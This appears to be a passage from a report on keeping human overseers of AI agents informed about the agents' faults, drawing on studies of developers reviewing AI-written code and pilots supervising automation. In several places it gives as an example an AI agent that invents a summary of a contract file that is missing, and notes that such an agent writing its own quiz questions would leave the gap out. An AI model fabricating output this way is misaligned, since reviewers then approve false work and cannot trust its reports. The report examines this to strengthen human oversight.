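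More generally, let g be the extra share of errors that she catches because of the quiz, m the number of outputs she could check in the time it takes, and N the number she would otherwise approve unchecked. The quiz is the better choice if

g > m/N

This leaves out the time she spends on extra checks when she remembers a fault, so the true threshold is somewhat higher. Nobody has measured g for overseers. It will be smaller if they are too rushed to act on what they remember.

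A written list of an agent's faults can't fully replace a reviewer's memory of them, because she has to realise that she needs to look something up. The list doesn't fade, and someone can correct it on the day of an update. But when the agent invents a summary of a missing contract, the summary reads like all the others, so the lawyer sees no reason to open the list. She could read the whole list before every approval, but at one minute per reading, that would take almost 17 hours a month for 1,000 approvals.

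The reviewer doesn't have to memorise everything on the list, though. If she remembers that scanned indexes cause trouble, she can look up exactly what the agent does with them. Quizzes for busy reviewers could therefore focus on when to be suspicious.

Reviewers can catch some faults without having to rely on memory. If software can recognise the situation, it can show a message such as "12 contracts listed, 11 files found" at the moment of the decision. This will work for a reviewer who is tired, new or in a hurry, and it raises r without any practice. If a check applies to every case and takes a few seconds, a short checklist is probably better than a quiz, because the reviewer doesn't have to decide when to use it. Messages and checklists are also easier to change after an update than what people have learned.

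Warnings become less useful when they are usually wrong. In the earlier example of an agent that fails on 40 of 100 cases with foreign currencies, a warning on those cases would be right 40 per cent of the time, so reviewers would have good reason to take it seriously. A warning that appeared on 300 cases to catch three errors would be right 1 per cent of the time, and reviewers would probably start dismissing it. Similarly, people given a long checklist might tick the boxes without doing the checks. These arguments are based on how the work is organised, and the experiments on stress and time limits don't test them.

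Reviewers still need to remember the faults that only a person can spot. Suppose the agent tends to summarise a contract's original terms even if the parties later agreed to different ones by phone. Software can't detect the error because nothing in the folder shows the change. The lawyer may know about the call because she was on it, but this will help only if she remembers that the agent doesn't know about it.

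## Observation of software teams and pilots who supervise automation

Software developers who approve code written by AI agents and airline pilots who monitor the computers flying the plane already do much the same job as an overseer of AI. Many of them are experienced, their mistakes have real consequences, and pilots may use the same system for years, so research on these groups can show what people still don't know after a lot of practice. But none of the researchers randomly assigned people to take quizzes or not, so their work can't show what a quiz would have changed.

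### Cognitive debt and comprehension gates

Cognitive debt is the gap between how well a person or team understands a piece of software and how well they need to understand it for their work. The gap widens when developers accept AI-written code without learning how it works. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources on the problem, most of them articles by practitioners. Teams may not notice the debt while the code works and passes its tests. One source describes a repair that takes ten minutes if somebody understands the system and four hours if nobody does.

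Cognitive debt concerns the code, so it isn't quite the same as a poor mental model of the AI agent that wrote it. A developer could understand every line without knowing that the agent tends to leave obsolete functions behind. The two problems are probably connected, though, because someone who can't follow the code will miss many of the agent's errors and so have little chance to learn which ones it tends to make.

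Many of the sources recommend what the review calls comprehension gates, which require developers to show that they understand AI-written code before they accept it. Some teams might ask the author of a change to explain how it could fail and why they chose that approach. A developer can also set up the agent to ask questions about the code and block the commit (the step that records a change in the project) until the developer can explain it. This stricter version comes from a blog by Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher who co-wrote the review. Another source proposes a quarterly audit of frequently changed, AI-written files to check whether two engineers can explain each one.

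Quizzing of this kind is easy to find. Storey (2026), in *Cognitive Tours*, lists three tools that question developers or prompt them to reflect. But the review by Tavantzis and colleagues collects what practitioners report and recommend, and doesn't measure how much developers remember after passing a gate. It also doesn't establish how common each practice is, because people who write blogs about AI aren't a representative sample of developers. Tavantzis and colleagues call for research on whether the practices work.

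The timing of a gate may also limit how much it helps memory. The agent asks its questions when the developer has just read the code, and the set-up doesn't require it to ask again. In the laboratory, repeated recall helped much more when people spaced it out. A gate could therefore ensure that somebody understood the code on the day it went in, but do little to ensure that they still understand it three months later. A team could easily repeat some of the questions later, though nobody seems to have tested this.

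Some teams have chosen to accept the debt. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed another 80. One interviewee said that a week's changes used to come to a few hundred lines and now come to ten or twenty thousand, so reviewers have started to give up. Another compared AI-generated code to a landmine but felt they had to keep going. The practitioners' main responses were to let AI do the maintenance, which 54 per cent of survey respondents rated as effective, and to keep good specifications and tests so that AI could rewrite the software from scratch (67 per cent). The practices in the survey did not include quizzing developers.

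These responses may reduce how much developers need to know about the code, but developers still need to know as much about the AI, because a team that relies on an agent for repairs has to notice when the repairs are bad.

That knowledge can become outdated without warning. Interviewees told Lyu and colleagues that an update from the model's supplier could make their whole system better or worse, even though they had changed nothing themselves. Safeguards they had built around an old weakness sometimes became useless or got in the way. These interviews are good evidence that model updates cause trouble in practice, but we can't learn from them how long people went on expecting the old behaviour.

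Written records become outdated too. Storey made more than 20 changes to a project in one evening with AI help. The next day, an AI tool compared the changes with the project's notes and found that one change contradicted a design decision the notes still listed as current. Anyone who had used those notes to write a quiz question about that decision would have taught the wrong answer. A firm could use a similar comparison to find quiz questions that need revising, but a person would still have to decide what the right answer is now.

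### Experiments on understanding AI-written code

A few experiments measure how much understanding people lose when AI writes for them. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) analysed the results of 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short program alone, produced another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in the participant's two programs and in a ready-made version of the third, and asked the participant to find them. Participants didn't know beforehand that they would be tested.

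| Program | Planted faults found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People were 20 per cent faster with their own code than with AI-written code and found 11 per cent more of the faults, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. Each program had four faults, so they missed about one extra fault for every three AI-written programs. The AI saved them about ten minutes of programming per task. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, Oertel and colleagues estimated that people needed 22 per cent less time per fault in their own code, but this estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 38 per cent.

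Memory seems to explain part of the gap. Participants said they had found 59 per cent of the faults in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 per cent in the AI-written code. People who copied more of the AI's code into their solution, or more of the task description into their prompts, also found faults more slowly. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so less capable programmers may have copied more.

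Professional experience didn't obviously help. Among people who rated their programming skill equally, each additional year of experience was associated with taking about 5 per cent longer per fault. Higher self-rated skill was associated with finding faults faster. This is weak evidence about senior developers, because there were only 35 participants and many were from universities.

The test took place in the same session as the programming, so it can't show how understanding fades over months. The tasks were also tiny, and the AI was a small model far behind current coding agents. A better agent might leave its users less to do, so that they learn less, or it might write clearer code that they understand more easily.

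According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without AI, then tested them all without it. The AI group scored 17 per cent lower, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010), and did not finish the learning task significantly faster. If scores follow a bell curve, about three quarters of the developers who worked without AI did better than the average developer who had used it. Developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

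Not every study finds a loss. Oertel and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 21 people worked with or without AI. The two groups understood the code about equally well overall, but people who let the AI steer their work struggled to explain the code. An experiment this small could miss a sizeable difference between the groups.

All of this research uses tests to measure the loss, not to prevent it. Shen and Tamkin, for example, used a quiz to find out what developers had learned. To find out whether quizzes prevent the loss, researchers would have to compare quizzing with rereading among developers who had all used the AI.

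The experiments also point to a problem other than forgetting. People who delegate their work may never learn how the code works, and recall practice can't strengthen a memory they don't have. A quiz for them would need good explanations after each question, and most of the benefit might come from reading those explanations.

### What experienced pilots got wrong

Pilots have supervised complicated automation for much longer than developers have. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. Pilots program a route and the system flies it. The system switches between many modes, sometimes without a command from the pilot.

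In a survey at one airline, 135 of 887 pilots described how the system had surprised them. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so we can't infer from the survey how common the problems were. In 54 reports, the system had rejected what a pilot typed in. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, and the correct format depended on the version. The confusion sometimes contributed to planes breaking altitude restrictions. These pilots had essentially the same problem as Hatherley's hypothetical doctor, who moves between hospitals with different versions of an AI system.

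Sarter and Woods then had 20 pilots fly a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown aircraft with this kind of automation for an average of about 1,000 hours, and the other six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the pilots did much worse in unusual situations.

Before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abort at 40 knots. At that speed, a system called the autothrottle is pushing the engines towards take-off power. If a pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting the autothrottle, it will move them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the disconnection step. When the researchers asked about it directly, three realised their mistake.

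During the final descent, air traffic control may suddenly tell a pilot to turn away from other traffic, and the pilot then has to leave the automatic approach mode. Seven pilots knew no way to do this. Another seven suggested at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't, so in a real emergency they might have tried a wrong method first.

The researchers also switched off the radio signal that guides the plane to the runway. Its indicator disappeared from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. People are bad at noticing that something is missing, so the law firm's reviewer is also unlikely to wonder why the agent hasn't warned her about a lost file.

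Sarter and Woods chose situations that they expected to cause trouble, so these failure rates don't apply to ordinary flights. They also tested each pilot only once, so we can't tell whether the pilots had forgotten how the autothrottle works or had never learned it. The aircraft and training date from the early 1990s.

A later study suggests that the problem persisted. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain events in which properly working automation had done something unexpected. The researchers received 178 usable questionnaires, and each pilot explained three of five events.

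| What the automation did | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|
| Flew past the approach path after a sharp turn towards it | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot had selected a lower altitude | 49% |
| Flew straight on after take-off although the pilot had selected a turn | 48% |
| Kept its old heading after the pilot had entered a new runway | 29% |
| Missed altitude limits during a programmed descent | 21% |

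Pilots can explain the easiest event from their knowledge of flying, because a person flying by hand will also overshoot the approach path if they turn towards it too sharply. The climb and the take-off involve automation rules that have no equivalent in manual flight. The two hardest cases result from how the computer stores and uses the flight plan, which pilots can't easily see. For example, entering a new runway may leave a gap in the plan, but only if the pilot does so after a certain point on the route.

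This pattern fits the distinction between knowing a domain and knowing a system. An expert reviewer can probably predict an AI's errors when they resemble a person's, such as misreading a badly drafted clause, but will do worse when the errors come from how the AI works. Five events are too few to prove this, and some of the pilots were explaining automation that their current aircraft didn't have.

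### Whether flight hours and recurrent checks protected them

In the study by Mauro and colleagues, how well pilots explained the events was not significantly related to their rank, total flying time, recent flying time, experience with automation or where they had learned about it. The captains had spent an average of about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft, and the first officers about 2,100. Only about 5 per cent of pilots said that they knew little about automation.

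Experienced pilots did better on some tasks in the simulator. Five of the six pilots who were finishing their training forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering new values, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods found major differences between the two groups on only three tasks, but with so few pilots they could have missed others.

They suggest several reasons why pilots don't learn more from flying. Pilots can usually manage with a few methods they know well, so they seldom notice gaps in their knowledge. The situations that would expose a gap are rare, and the displays often don't make clear what the system is doing. After the simulation, one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Someone who doesn't know about a gap has no reason to study, which is a good argument for testing experienced overseers on rare cases even if the test doesn't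 improve their memory.

Casner, Heraldez and Jones (2007), in *Retention of Aeronautical Knowledge*, concluded that pilots need to keep studying or rehearsing what they know even if they routinely fly or teach, have recent flight experience and complete the required flight reviews. They found no simple measure that determines what pilots remember and forget. This evidence is about pilots' general knowledge, such as weather, rather than automation.

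The finding suggests that a firm shouldn't assume its overseers are up to date just because they use the system daily and attend an occasional refresher. It doesn't show that regular tests are ineffective. Pilots might have known even less without flight reviews, and there is no comparison group because every pilot has to take them. An occasional review is also very different from short, spaced quizzes with feedback.

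What a check covers may matter as much as how often it happens. At the end of their training for the 737-300, pilots had to pass a four-hour simulator check. Its automation tasks included entering a flight plan, programming a holding pattern and setting up an approach. These closely resemble the routine tasks that most of the 20 pilots could do, though we can't credit the check for this, since pilots also do such tasks at work. But pilots could pass the check without knowing what the autothrottle does when they abort a take-off at 40 knots.

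Questions about facts wouldn't necessarily have revealed the problem either. Three of the 20 pilots knew how the autothrottle changes mode during take-off but didn't apply this to the aborted take-off. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, and recommend continuing training in which pilots practise unusual situations without risk. For a quiz, this means describing a situation and asking what the person would do, because a pilot may be able to state the speed at which a mode changes without seeing why it matters.

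### When a mandatory quiz becomes a formality

People who must pass a quiz before they can continue working have a reason to look for the quickest way through it. A developer facing a deadline might memorise the expected phrases, copy a colleague's answer or paste in an explanation from another AI. None of the studies of developers or pilots tested this, so the danger is an inference from the incentives.

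Some indirect evidence supports this. In the trial with family physicians, the advantage from repeated questions was less than half as large a year later, when the questions had new wording. The delay probably explains part of the drop, but part may be because people had learned to recognise the questions, even though these physicians weren't trying to get past a gate. Builders of coding agents have seen a similar problem with AI. One of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed said that developers tune their agents to public benchmarks so heavily that the scores become useless within about three months.

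Memorised answers would spoil a quiz both as practice and as a way to find out what people don't know. Suppose a share u of the answers are right because people understand the system, and people have memorised a share s of the remaining answers. The average score on the old questions is then

P = u + (1 − u)s

If u = 0.6 and s = 0.9, the score is 0.96. A manager would see 96 per cent and conclude that the team understands the agent almost perfectly, although its members would get only 60 per cent on equally difficult new questions. A firm can estimate this gap by mixing a few new questions into every quiz and comparing the scores on new and old questions.

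Another weakness of a gate run by an AI is that the agent may leave the same thing out of the code, the questions and the model answers if it writes all three. For example, an agent that has invented a summary of a missing contract is unlikely to ask the reviewer what happened to the file. People who know how the agent fails should therefore write at least some of the questions, or check them against cases they have tried themselves.

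Tavantzis and colleagues advise firms to measure understanding only at the team level and to keep it out of performance reviews, because developers might otherwise hide what they don't know. That advice is hard to reconcile with a gate that blocks one person's work, since colleagues may well notice. The review suggests treating a missing explanation as a gap to close before the change goes in, not as a reason to reject it. A colleague could go through the code with the developer and ask again the following week, using a different example.
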